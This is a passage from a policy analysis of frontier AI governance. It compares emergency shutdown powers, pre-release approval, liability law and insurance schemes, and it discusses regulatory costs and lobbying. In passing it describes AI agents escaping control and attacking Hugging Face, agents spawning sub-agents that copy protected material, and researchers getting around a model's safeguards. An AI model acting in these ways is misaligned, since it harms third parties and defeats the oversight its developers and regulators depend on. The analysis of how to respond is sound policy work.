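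Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators could have tested the model a month earlier, before the company began using it. If the fault appeared only later, an embedded evaluator could report it on day 0, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order the same day. This would be the fastest lawful response of the five, but it depends on evaluators already being in place. Because the emergency powers would take effect long before most of the bill's other measures, the Secretary could at first stop models without federal standards to judge them by. Lutnick did much the same, but with less clear authority.

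Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing from the other side if the danger is urgent enough. If Anthropic's draft followed ordinary court procedure, the government could ask for an order on day 3 and have the model shut off by day 4, the same day as under the FRONTIER Act. An order issued without notice normally lasts no more than 14 days and can be extended once for the same length, so the company would get a full hearing before an independent judge by about day 32. At that point, a company under the FRONTIER Act might still be waiting for the Secretary's decision.

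The difficulty with a court order is proving that it is needed. The inspector has some suspicious logs and a theory about what the model will do next, but the company's engineers know far more about the model. If a judge required convincing evidence that disaster was imminent, he or she might refuse the order until the attack had begun. Anthropic's draft is therefore the hardest of the five for an official to abuse and probably the most likely to leave a dangerous model running.

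Under Lieu and Moran's bill, too, Homeland Security might have to wait for a model to escape before ordering a shutdown. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write rules on which incidents qualify, and a model that is only looking for a way to escape may not count as a loss of control. When the department issued an order, though, the company would already have built and maintained a way to shut the model down.

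The method Commerce used in June would be quick, because a letter takes effect without notice or a hearing, but it would suit this case badly. Export controls would cut off the company's foreign employees, possibly including some who watch for problems, while its American employees kept using the model.

The fines might not deter a large developer. FRONTIER's maximum of $10 million a day comes to $3.65 billion a year, and a company might earn more than that from its best model. The prison terms for wilful violations are probably a stronger deterrent, because executives can't pass them on to shareholders.

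### Is a veto before release the only one that works?

Many advocates of binding public rules think government must be able to block a model before its release, because nobody can recall published weights. An order under the July FRONTIER Act, for example, would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps them break it, but not an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights.

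Most leading American models run on their developers' own servers, so an order issued after release can still stop them, as Lutnick's letter to Anthropic showed. Some harm might already have occurred by then.

The Fable 5 case also shows a limit of prior approval. Researchers at another company found the weakness after release. A 30-day government review might have caught it, or officials might have approved the model and then been slower to act because withdrawing it would mean admitting a mistake. A regulator with a veto would still need the power to reverse its approval.

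Stopping a model at release would be too late to prevent the danger in the worked example, as it would have been for the attack on Hugging Face. Irreversibility is a reason to require permission before the steps that are hardest to undo, such as publishing weights or giving a powerful new model broad access to a company's own systems. It is a much weaker reason to require permission before every update to a model that developers can switch off in minutes.

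Reviewers also need a rule for what happens if they miss their deadline. De Mooy would let the developer release the model unless government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. This protects developers from indefinite delay, but, like OpenAI's blueprint, it could allow a dangerous model to be released because the agency didn't finish its review in time. A reasonable compromise would allow release by default for hosted models but require an explicit decision for open-weight models.

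### Does a veto become political control?

Accelerationists warned that officials would use power over models for purposes unrelated to safety. There are grounds to suspect that they did so in Anthropic's case. The company had been in a legal fight since February 2026 with the Defense Department, which wanted to designate it a "supply chain risk". The Commerce Department gave Anthropic no detailed written reasons for the June restriction and no chance to fix the fault first. The Center for American Progress adds that, while the criteria for access stay secret, an administration could give one party's national committee a new model before an election and deny it to the other's.

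Other facts suggest a real concern about safety. Amazon's researchers had got around the safeguards. Commerce lifted the restriction in less than three weeks, while the company's dispute with the Defense Department continued. Officials also delayed OpenAI's next model, although OpenAI was on better terms with the administration. The Center concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos.

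The public evidence fits either explanation, which is a serious problem with secret decisions. The episode also complicates the accelerationist argument, because refusing to create a legal veto didn't prevent officials from exercising one. They used an old law in a new way, without the deadlines, written findings or hearing that a new statute could have required.

A statute would reduce the danger of political control but not remove it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, decides whether to stop a model and also chooses the hearing officer. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary for AI Security and must consult that official, but can overrule them. A court can hear the case only later, and may overturn the order only for serious faults, such as a decision that is arbitrary or contrary to law.

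American censorship law offers a stricter procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a state film censor had to decide quickly, go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and carry the burden of proof. Courts haven't settled whether releasing an AI model is speech, though Legion makes a related argument about Fable 5 in its lawsuit. Congress could borrow the procedure whatever they decide. The Secretary could still stop a model at once but would have to justify the order to a judge within, say, 14 days. In the worked example, that would bring the first court hearing forward from as late as day 49 to day 18.

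### A record that could settle the dispute

Officials could publish a good deal about these decisions without revealing how to misuse a model. Export rules have long stated the technical limits above which a product needs a licence, while the government keeps its testing methods secret. De Mooy proposes something similar for AI. The public would know which kinds of ability trigger a review, how many reviews took place, how long each lasted and how it ended. Officials would give written reasons for every decision, removing only the sensitive parts, and the developer could appeal to another government authority.

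Annual totals alone wouldn't reveal political bias. Suppose the government reviews 20 models in a year, half of them from companies that have criticised the president. It blocks four of the critics' models and only one of the others. Even if officials had picked the five blocked models at random, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about 30% of the time.

A better test would be for an inspector general to remove the companies' names from the case files and ask technical experts with security clearances whether they would have made the same decisions. The experts would recognise some of the models, so the test wouldn't be perfectly blind. But if they agreed with most orders against friendly companies and rejected most against critics, the accelerationist charge would be hard to deny.

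To test the safety claim, officials should record when someone first found each serious danger, whether the model was in training, internal use or public release at the time, and how long it took to stop the model. If reviewers find most dangers just before release, the case for requiring approval at that stage is strong. If most appear during internal use, approval has to come earlier, and if most appear after release, quick withdrawal matters more than approval.

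The record also has to include decisions not to act. An official who favours a company can help it by ignoring a warning, which leaves no order to publish or challenge. The July FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish final orders, but not provisional orders that lapse or referrals that the Secretary declines. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the referrals, so somebody outside the federal government would know about them. To let the public judge too, Congress could require the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within a few days and publish the answer once the danger had passed.

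## Can liability and insurance keep developers careful?

A person injured by an AI model can sue its developer without an official's permission, which is part of liability's appeal to people who distrust regulators. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the surest route to safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that David Sacks also thinks existing liability law works better than new rules. How far they are right depends on what a victim has to prove and how much a developer can pay.

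### What a victim would have to prove

A lawsuit by Hugging Face against OpenAI over the July attack would be a useful test of liability, because Hugging Face was attacked as an outsider, not as a customer, and no human directed the individual steps.

Under *negligence*, the plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused damage the law compensates. The plaintiff would have some good evidence, because OpenAI's engineers had seen odd traffic weeks before the attack. But American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. They also tend to examine particular precautions, such as how well OpenAI isolated its tests, and rarely ask whether a company should have been doing the work at all.

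*Product liability* makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product. In a case about a product's design, the victim usually has to show that a safer design was available or that the warnings were inadequate. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that a leading summary of American law defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially". Software isn't obviously tangible. Even if a court decided that it was, Hugging Face would probably lose because OpenAI hadn't distributed the experimental models involved in the attack.

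Under *strict liability*, a defendant pays whether or not it was careless. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which remain seriously risky however careful people are. Hugging Face wouldn't have to work out what OpenAI should have done differently, which is hard for an outsider. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to train fewer risky models, or to train them later, because they must pay even for accidents they couldn't reasonably have prevented. But no American court seems to have classified frontier AI as abnormally dangerous.

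### Cause, misuse and software

Even under strict liability, the victim has to prove that the model caused the harm. Suppose 4% of terrorists who try to make a certain pathogen would succeed without AI, and a model raises that to 6%. When one of them succeeds, the chance that he needed the model is (6 − 4) / 6, or one in three. Civil courts usually require a cause to be more likely than not, so the victims of every attack would lose, although the model caused a third of the attacks. If the model raised the success rate to 10%, the chance would be 60%, and the developer might have to pay for every attack.

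The developer would also blame the terrorist. Courts are reluctant to make one party pay for another's crime, and usually do so only if the crime was foreseeable. The disclosure laws might help victims show this, because a published safety framework lists the kinds of misuse that the developer expects and tests for. The developer would then find it hard to argue that an attack of that kind was unforeseeable.

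Sometimes an AI agent causes harm without any person having committed a crime. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy a huge amount of protected material. The user didn't ask for that, the developer didn't know about it, and nobody can sue the agents because they aren't legal persons. The main American law against hacking has a similar gap because it requires proof of intent. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet "no one could be liable under current law."

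Mukherjee and Chang propose treating features of the system as evidence about the people behind it. How the agent pursued its goal would serve as evidence of intent, what it could predict as evidence of foresight, and its safety design as evidence of the developer's standard of care. This would give a court something to examine, but it could also lead to long arguments between experts about what an agent was "trying" to do.

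Courts are closer to settling whether a model counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued over a chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim proceed in 2025 (UIC Law Library, *AI as a Product*). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeal court considered the claim. In June 2026, a German court ruled that Google is liable for false statements in its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, according to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026).

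The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. But only individuals can claim under it, and only for products that a company has put on the market, so it wouldn't help a European company in Hugging Face's position. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for an AI liability law after the agent incidents of 2026, some of which occurred in testing.

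### When lawsuits work better than rules

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard way to choose between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which compares them on four conditions.

| Condition | Which tool it favours | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows more than government about the risk and how to reduce it | Liability, because the company can choose the precautions | True of most technical risks, less so of classified weapons knowledge |
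| The company can't pay for all the harm it might do | Regulation | True of catastrophes, but not of most harm to individual users |
| The company might escape a lawsuit, because the harm is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace | Regulation | Often true, especially when a criminal used several tools |
| Running the system is expensive | Usually liability, because courts act only after harm, while a regulator has to check everyone | A weak consideration, because there are only about five leading developers |

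Shavell concluded that society often needs both liability and regulation. Regulators don't know enough to set perfect rules, and companies don't expect to pay for all the harm they cause, so each tool makes up for some of the other's failings. He also thought a company that obeys the rules should generally remain liable, because otherwise it has no reason to take precautions the regulator didn't think of.

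His conditions suggest relying on liability for some types of harm and regulation for others. Liability should work fairly well when a chatbot gives one person dangerous medical advice, because the victim is easy to identify, the conversation is on record, and the developer can pay. It should work worst when a model contributes to a pandemic, because all the conditions except the first then favour regulation or matter little.

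### Harm larger than the company

Economists call a company *judgment-proof* if it couldn't pay the full damages for harm it might cause. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is 0.1% × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, so any precaution that removes the risk for less than $1 billion is worth taking. But a developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected damages are 0.1% × $50 billion, or $50 million. If it considered only money, it would reject a $200 million safeguard that prevented the full $1 billion of expected harm.

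The leading developers are worth much more than $50 billion. At $500 billion, roughly OpenAI's valuation in October 2025, expected damages rise to $500 million, still only half the expected harm. The true figure would be lower, because much of a developer's value is a forecast of future profits, which would shrink after a disaster, and a court can't collect money the company never earns.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) finds little evidence that the major developers are judgment-proof in the usual sense. This is consistent with the example because he counts accidents above $100 million as catastrophic, and a large developer could pay for many of those. The problem grows with the size of the harm and is worst for the disasters that frontier laws mainly address.

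There is good evidence that the problem affects smaller companies. Texas made oil and gas producers post a bond or otherwise show they could pay to clean up their wells. Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that about one producer in twenty left the industry almost immediately. Those that left were mostly small and tended to have poor environmental records. Pollution then fell sharply. But the largest fifth of producers didn't change their output, so a modest insurance requirement might drive out a reckless start-up but have little effect on Google or OpenAI.

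### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes making developers pay in advance for some of the damages that nobody could collect after a catastrophe. Courts would treat the training and use of some advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. When a model did limited harm that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay the victim's losses plus punitive damages reflecting the disaster that might have happened.

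In the example, the $50 billion developer's expected damages are $950 million less than the expected harm. Suppose the same kind of fault has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident first. If a court then ordered the developer to pay $9.5 billion, the developer would face an extra expected cost of 10% × $9.5 billion, which equals the missing $950 million. It could pay that award, so its incentives would be right.

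The result depends heavily on how often a near miss comes first. If the chance were 1%, the award would have to be $95 billion, nearly twice what the company is worth, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. In this example, the developer could pay the award only if the chance were at least about 2%. A model that behaved well until it was able to do enormous damage might give no warning, and Weil's proposal would then have no effect.

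Courts would also struggle to set the size of an award, because a jury would have to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that didn't happen, and two juries could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages will rarely be constitutional at ten or more times the victim's actual loss. After an accident that cost $10 million, an award of $9.5 billion would be 950 times the loss. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court did uphold an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage, but that defendant had acted in bad faith. Most states require recklessness or something worse before a court may award punitive damages, so Weil's proposal would probably need legislation.

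The most practical objection is that liability could encourage secrecy. OpenAI's announcement of its July incident led Anthropic to look for similar faults and find them. If each admission could cost billions of dollars, developers would search their logs less carefully and their lawyers would fight every disclosure. Greatly reducing damages for developers that report promptly would ease this problem, but it would also weaken the incentive the damages were meant to create.

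The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) similarly argues that developers should face consequences for limited harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely, even if the state can't prove that their safety plans were inadequate. It wants developers to consider what would make a system safe, not just what paperwork would protect them in court.

### How an insurer can act like a regulator

Insurance could make a developer pay every year for the risk of a disaster, even if the disaster never happens. The insurer sets the premium according to how likely it thinks a claim is. It can inspect the company before covering it, require particular safeguards, and refuse to pay if the company breaks the terms. It can also exclude risks it thinks it can't price.

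But insurance also makes people less careful, because someone else will pay for their accidents. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Insurers reduce it by making customers pay part of each claim and by charging higher premiums to those who take more risks. Trout's article is about when these efforts do more good than the moral hazard does harm.

Trout thinks an insurer can improve on the existing situation only if something already makes companies take too little care. Customers often push companies to be more careful about faulty products by no longer buying things that hurt them. An outsider whose hospital is attacked by an escaped model can't put that pressure on the developer. He therefore expects insurance to help most with rare, very large accidents that injure people who aren't customers.

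He finds several reasons why frontier developers may take too little care even if they can pay:

- They are racing for market share, and safety work can take longer to pay off than a new product does.
- Safety research is expensive at the start, and rivals can copy much of what it finds.
- One company's accident could damage the reputation of the whole industry, but that company wouldn't bear the whole cost.
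- Young companies with confident founders tend to underestimate rare disasters.

An insurer covering all the developers could correct some of this. It would gain from safety research that benefited any of its customers, so it could pay for work that no single developer would. American car insurers did something similar when they set up a research institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes safety ratings.

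Ordinary insurers are unlikely to provide that kind of cover on their own. They usually exclude the largest catastrophes, and competition can push them to charge too little. Trout prefers a law that would require a few major developers to buy cover for catastrophic accidents and encourage them to form a specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A developer couldn't meet the requirement with a subsidiary that insured only that developer, because it would be promising to pay for its own accidents.

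In a mutual of five equal members, each would bear a fifth of the cost of anyone's accident. OpenAI would then have a strong reason to care about xAI's security, and the contract would let the mutual's inspectors check it. But the members are fierce competitors and might not trust a shared inspector with their secrets. They would also jointly own the body that decided how strict to be with them. Safety terms agreed through a mutual could also attract an antitrust suit, like the one over the proposed slowdown, unless Congress protected them.

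Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, though he says it didn't fund the research. His argument relies mainly on economic theory and examples from other industries, and he doesn't estimate how much insurance would improve AI safety.

Insurance discounts may do little to make a large developer more careful. Suppose a developer buys $10 billion of cover against a disaster that would cause $1 trillion in damage and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. Before the insurer's costs, a fair premium is $10 million a year. Safeguards that halve the risk would save the developer $5 million a year, which it could earn in a few hours. The discount would be large only if the cover were close to the full $1 trillion, which no insurer could provide. If the law forbade developers to operate without insurance, an insurer's power to refuse cover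 would probably matter more than its prices, and a private company would in effect be issuing licences.

Cyber insurance is also a discouraging example. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022) found that when a customer is hacked, insurers often put lawyers in charge of the investigation. To keep the findings out of court, the lawyers sometimes told technical investigators not to write a report. This protected the customer from lawsuits, but other companies and the insurers themselves learned less from the attack.

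Insurance also can't make up for a lack of liability. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's frontier AI report, points out that companies which don't expect to pay for harm have no reason to insure against it. Requiring them to buy insurance wouldn't solve this, because premiums would depend on what courts made them pay, not on the damage they did. So far, developers seem to have little coverage. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks, and that one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower.

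### Nuclear power's shared insurance

The closest precedent for such a mutual is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private companies wouldn't build nuclear plants if one accident could bankrupt them. It now works in layers:

1. Each plant's owner buys $500 million of private insurance for the site.
2. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, up to about $158 million for each reactor, plus a small surcharge.
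3. Together these layers provide roughly $16 billion, which is also the limit of the industry's liability.
4. Congress decides what to do about any harm above the limit.

A nuclear plant's owner pays for an accident even if a supplier made the faulty part, so victims don't have to work out whom to sue. After a serious release of radiation, the owner also gives up most of its legal defences. Victims therefore have a much simpler case than they would against an AI developer.

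The government at first provided most of the money. Trout writes that it charged plants an essentially flat fee regardless of risk, and later shifted the burden to the industry. He still counts this as a partial success, because a clear promise of public help persuaded private companies to accept more of the cost than they otherwise would have.

The system has paid for one major accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, which cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs. A much larger accident would exhaust it. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost ¥21.5 trillion, then nearly $190 billion, including dismantling the plant. That is more than ten times what the American pool contains.

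The 1979 accident also led the industry to create a private inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and a mutual insurer that covers the plants themselves and considers the institute's ratings. This arrangement resembles what Trout wants for AI. The effect of these private bodies is difficult to separate from that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant if the private bodies failed.

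Trout proposes making AI developers strictly liable for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. They alone would pay, but only up to a maximum. This arrangement would make insurance easier to sell, but a low maximum would recreate the judgment-proof problem by law. With a maximum of $16 billion, a developer in the trillion-dollar example would face expected damages of only $16 million, less than a third of what the $50 billion company faced.

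### The suits against OpenAI

By late 2026 the lawsuits against OpenAI were the main test of American liability law. Florida sued the company in June, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people who were considering suicide or violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

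No court seems to have reached a final judgment in any of these cases. Even so, they may change how chatbots treat vulnerable users, because a company can redesign a product to avoid the next lawsuit. But nearly all of them concern harm to users, the kind of harm for which liability already works best. California's November suit over the Hugging Face attack is much closer to the problem of catastrophic risk. However, the state brought it under its consumer protection and public nuisance laws, so it may not establish what a private victim could recover.

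### Proposals to widen or narrow liability

The SAFE AI Act would fill the gap that Weil identified. Hashim and colleagues call its liability rules ambitious because developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would no longer need to prove that a human at OpenAI intended the attack. The word "unintended" could cause disputes in mixed cases, such as when a customer asks an agent to test his own network and it then breaks into a neighbour's.

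Rep. Lori Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for outsiders to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The AI LEAD Act would create federal claims for harm from AI systems, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which favours strict rules, has produced two model bills for state legislatures. NBC News reported that a bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, would instead protect developers when trained professionals use their tools.

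| Proposal | What it would do | When the developer pays or is protected |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Cover unintended actions by models against third parties | Pays for the harm; Congress has yet to debate the details |
| CLAIM Act draft | Help third parties sue over harm by AI agents | Pays even if it took reasonable care |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Cover hacking by models | Pays if it failed to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills |
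| AI LEAD Act | Let individuals, groups and attorneys general sue in federal court | Pays for defective design or failure to warn, among other faults |
| Model bill on strict liability | Cover catastrophic harm by frontier models | Pays without proof of carelessness or a defect |
| Model bill on product liability | Declare frontier models products and their developers manufacturers | Pays for defects, unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably |
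| Lummis's bill | Protect developers of tools for doctors, lawyers and other professionals | Protected unless reckless or guilty of wilful misconduct |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Protect frontier developers even when 100 people die or damage reaches $1 billion | Protected if it published safety reports and wasn't reckless or acting intentionally |

The model bills would also void contracts in which a developer makes its business customers pay for the developer's own liability. Otherwise, a developer could use its bargaining power to pass the cost to a small company that cannot make the model safer.

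Illinois's SB 3444 would remove liability for carelessness in the cases where the harm is greatest. *Wired* reported that OpenAI supported the bill. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's June blueprint, which opposed "blanket safe harbors", unless the company thinks a safe harbour is not "blanket" if developers must publish reports and avoid recklessness. Ball's safe harbour would at least require a developer to satisfy a private standard first. Neither the bill nor Ball's proposal follows Shavell's advice that a company should usually remain liable even after complying with the rules.

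Accelerationists disagree about liability. Bessent and Sacks prefer lawsuits to licences. Ball's draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball 2025), would strengthen judge-made liability law while pausing what he calls a patchwork of precautionary rules. Thierer objects to open-ended liability, and Lummis's office says outdated rules expose developers to unlimited legal risk. Those who argue that existing liability law makes a regulator unnecessary have a particular reason to close its gaps, because if nobody can sue when an AI agent attacks a stranger, liability law is no alternative to regulation for that kind of harm.

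A serious argument against strict liability is that it would discourage innovation. LawAI replies that developers would only be paying for the harm they cause. But if innovators keep as little of the benefit as Nordhaus estimated, a developer that pays for all the harm might abandon a model that would have done far more good than damage. Limiting strict liability to catastrophes, as one of the model bills does, would reduce this problem, because most useful products have no realistic chance of causing one.

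Safety advocates mostly want liability in addition to public rules. The minimum demands in the coalition's September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), didn't include new liability rules. A 2024 Lawfare article co-written by Markus Anderljung presents lawsuits as one tool among several, partly because Congress might take a long time to create a regulator. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would leave existing claims and agencies' powers in place. Some senators from both parties want to go further, with criminal as well as civil liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

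### What rulings and insurance records could show

A suit by an outsider harmed by an escaped agent would produce the most informative ruling. If the outsider won under ordinary negligence law, Bessent and Sacks could reasonably say that existing law was enough for cases of that size. If a judge dismissed the suit because no human intended the attack, or because the losses were only financial, Congress would know which gap to close. A case about criminal misuse would show whether developers have to pay for crimes they had predicted in their own safety frameworks.

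Courts are unlikely to hear a case about a catastrophe in time to show whether liability prevents them. Researchers could instead study how developers respond to smaller losses. Company records from the ChatGPT cases should show whether managers had rejected safeguards that engineers proposed, and whether they changed their minds after the company was sued. Even if they did, that would be weak evidence that liability makes developers careful about disasters too large for any company to pay for.

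A state could test whether insurance would make developers more careful by asking several insurers to quote for the same $1 billion of cover for imaginary developers that differ only in their safeguards. If better safeguards made the cover much cheaper, and real developers adopted them to get the lower price, insurers would be doing some of a regulator's work. If the quotes hardly changed, or every policy excluded loss of control and biological weapons, requiring insurance would add to developers' costs without making them much more careful.

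## What regulation costs, and which government should impose it

Audits, licences and compulsory insurance cost developers money or slow them down. Accelerationists think the public is worse off as a result, with fewer inventions, less competition and a smaller lead over China. Economists have measured some of these effects in other industries, but apparently not yet for frontier AI.

### What regulation has done to innovation elsewhere

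French firms take on many extra legal duties when they hire their 50th employee, which provides an unusually clear test of how regulation affects innovation. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen matched French firms' tax records to their patents. The share of firms that patent normally rises with size, but it dropped sharply just below 50 employees. When foreign demand for their products grew, most firms patented more, but those just under the threshold hardly responded. The economists estimated that the rules cut total French innovation by a little over 5%. The loss was mostly in small improvements and much less in radical inventions, presumably because a big success justifies taking on the extra duties.

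The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, seems to have had a larger effect on mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and new launches fell by half. Nobody can predict which new app will become popular, so the missing launches probably included some apps that people would have valued. But the law covered any app with European users, so there was no unaffected group to compare with, and other changes in the store may explain part of the fall.

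Neither of these laws made companies wait for permission, so drug regulation is a closer comparison for licensing. In 1962 Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that new drugs worked, in addition to being safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year had fallen by more than half. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) then compared the United States with Britain, which didn't require such proof at the time. Over the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Developing drugs was therefore getting harder even without the requirement, but the American rules may have doubled the research cost of each new drug.

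Approval can also be slowest for the most original products. Ariel Stern (2017) found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk medical device to American regulators waited about seven months, or 34%, longer than later applicants. Frontier models would often be the first of their kind too, and could face similar delays.

Regulation sometimes increases the kind of innovation it rewards. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) compared European companies that had to buy permits for their carbon emissions with similar companies whose plants were too small to be covered. The permit scheme raised the regulated companies' low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% without reducing their other patenting. A rule that made safety a condition of selling AI might likewise shift research money towards safety.

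These results apply to some AI rules much better than others. A French firm could avoid its new duties by not hiring one more person, but a developer near SB 53's threshold would have to turn away revenue to avoid writing a safety framework, and hardly any would do that. The GDPR applied to millions of app makers, many of them tiny, whereas SB 53 puts its main duties on a handful of rich companies. The French and GDPR studies are therefore weak evidence against disclosure laws. The drug and device studies are better evidence against requiring approval before release, although drug trials follow patients for years and testing a model might take weeks. All of these figures leave out the harm a rule prevented, so they can't be used to judge whether the rule was worth having.

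Europe could provide a more direct test. Researchers could record how many days each frontier model takes to reach European users after its American launch, and ask developers for the reason. If the delays grew after the Commission gained the power to fine in August 2026, and developers' internal schedules listed the AI Act as the reason, accelerationists would have good evidence from the AI industry itself that regulation delays releases.

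### What compliance costs a frontier developer

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how much of a frontier developer's spending goes to complying with SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Most of the available figures are for other laws.

Rinehart's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025) used four language models to estimate that a California bill on automated decisions would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. That bill would have covered ordinary businesses that use software to make important decisions. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* starts from California's privacy rules, which also apply mainly to ordinary businesses. In Europe, a 2021 study for the Commission put the extra cost of the draft AI Act at up to 17% of the investment in an AI system. The researchers meant this figure only for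 "high-risk" uses, such as hiring software, at companies that didn't already meet any of the requirements, but critics applied it to all AI spending. The draft they studied didn't yet contain the rules for general-purpose models.

A closer figure comes from the US Commerce Department, which proposed in September 2024 that developers using more than 10^26 operations to train a model report to it quarterly on their training runs, security and safety tests. It expected this to take all the companies together about 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $1 million at $200 an hour. The proposal never took effect, so nobody knows if the estimate was right.

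Even a much higher figure would be small for these companies. Suppose SB 53 required 50 full-time staff costing $500,000 each, or $25 million a year. That would be 5% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. A developer that spent $10 billion over three years, the July FRONTIER Act's test for a "very large" one, would spend 0.75% of that on compliance. In practice SB 53 can cost far less. Bullock points out that xAI complies with a bare-bones framework that describes its practices only in general terms. But a rule that a company can satisfy so cheaply probably doesn't improve safety much.

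Delaying a release could cost a developer much more than writing reports. If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, a 30-day review delays about $820 million of sales. The developer wouldn't lose all of that, because customers can keep using the previous model, but the loss could easily exceed the cost of the reports. The accelerationist argument about cost is therefore fairly weak against disclosure and much stronger against licensing. Regulators could resolve much of the dispute over cost by requiring developers to record the staff hours each rule takes and the days each review adds to a release.

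### Thresholds and regulatory capture

Fixed compliance costs favour large companies. A compliance programme that costs $5 million a year takes 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million, but 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion. The GDPR seems to have favoured large companies in this way. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg examined more than 27,000 websites and found that, a week after the law took effect, sites had cut the number of outside technology firms they used by 15%. They mostly dropped smaller firms, so the market became about 17% more concentrated.

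Legislators address this problem with thresholds. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the bill an "eviction notice" for the state's AI start-ups. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* countered that the version before the governor covered only companies that had spent over $100 million on computing. *SB 53 FAQs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about an earlier version of California's bill, cites estimates that training a model above the threshold costs tens of millions of dollars. A California Legislature analysis quotes supporters who say the covered companies spend hundreds of millions. Companies with budgets that large can probably afford a safety framework.

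The computing threshold will protect small companies less as computing gets cheaper. If the price of a training run halves every year, a run that costs $80 million today will cost $10 million in three years, and a start-up could then exceed the threshold. This is a good reason to keep the revenue test, under which the start-up would have only the lighter duties until its revenue grew.

But thresholds don't stop large companies from capturing their regulator, and may make it easier. Five rich companies can agree on what they want from an agency and pay experts to argue for it at every meeting, while each member of the public has little reason to follow the details. How much these companies spend on politics and what they ask for is therefore relevant to anyone who worries about capture.

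### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

OpenAI's federal lobbying spending nearly doubled to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic's nearly tripled to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, about the same as in earlier years. Anthropic alone had overtaken Nvidia by the second quarter (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta led the large technology companies in the third quarter with $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Some of this lobbying concerned data centres and other subjects unrelated to model safety.

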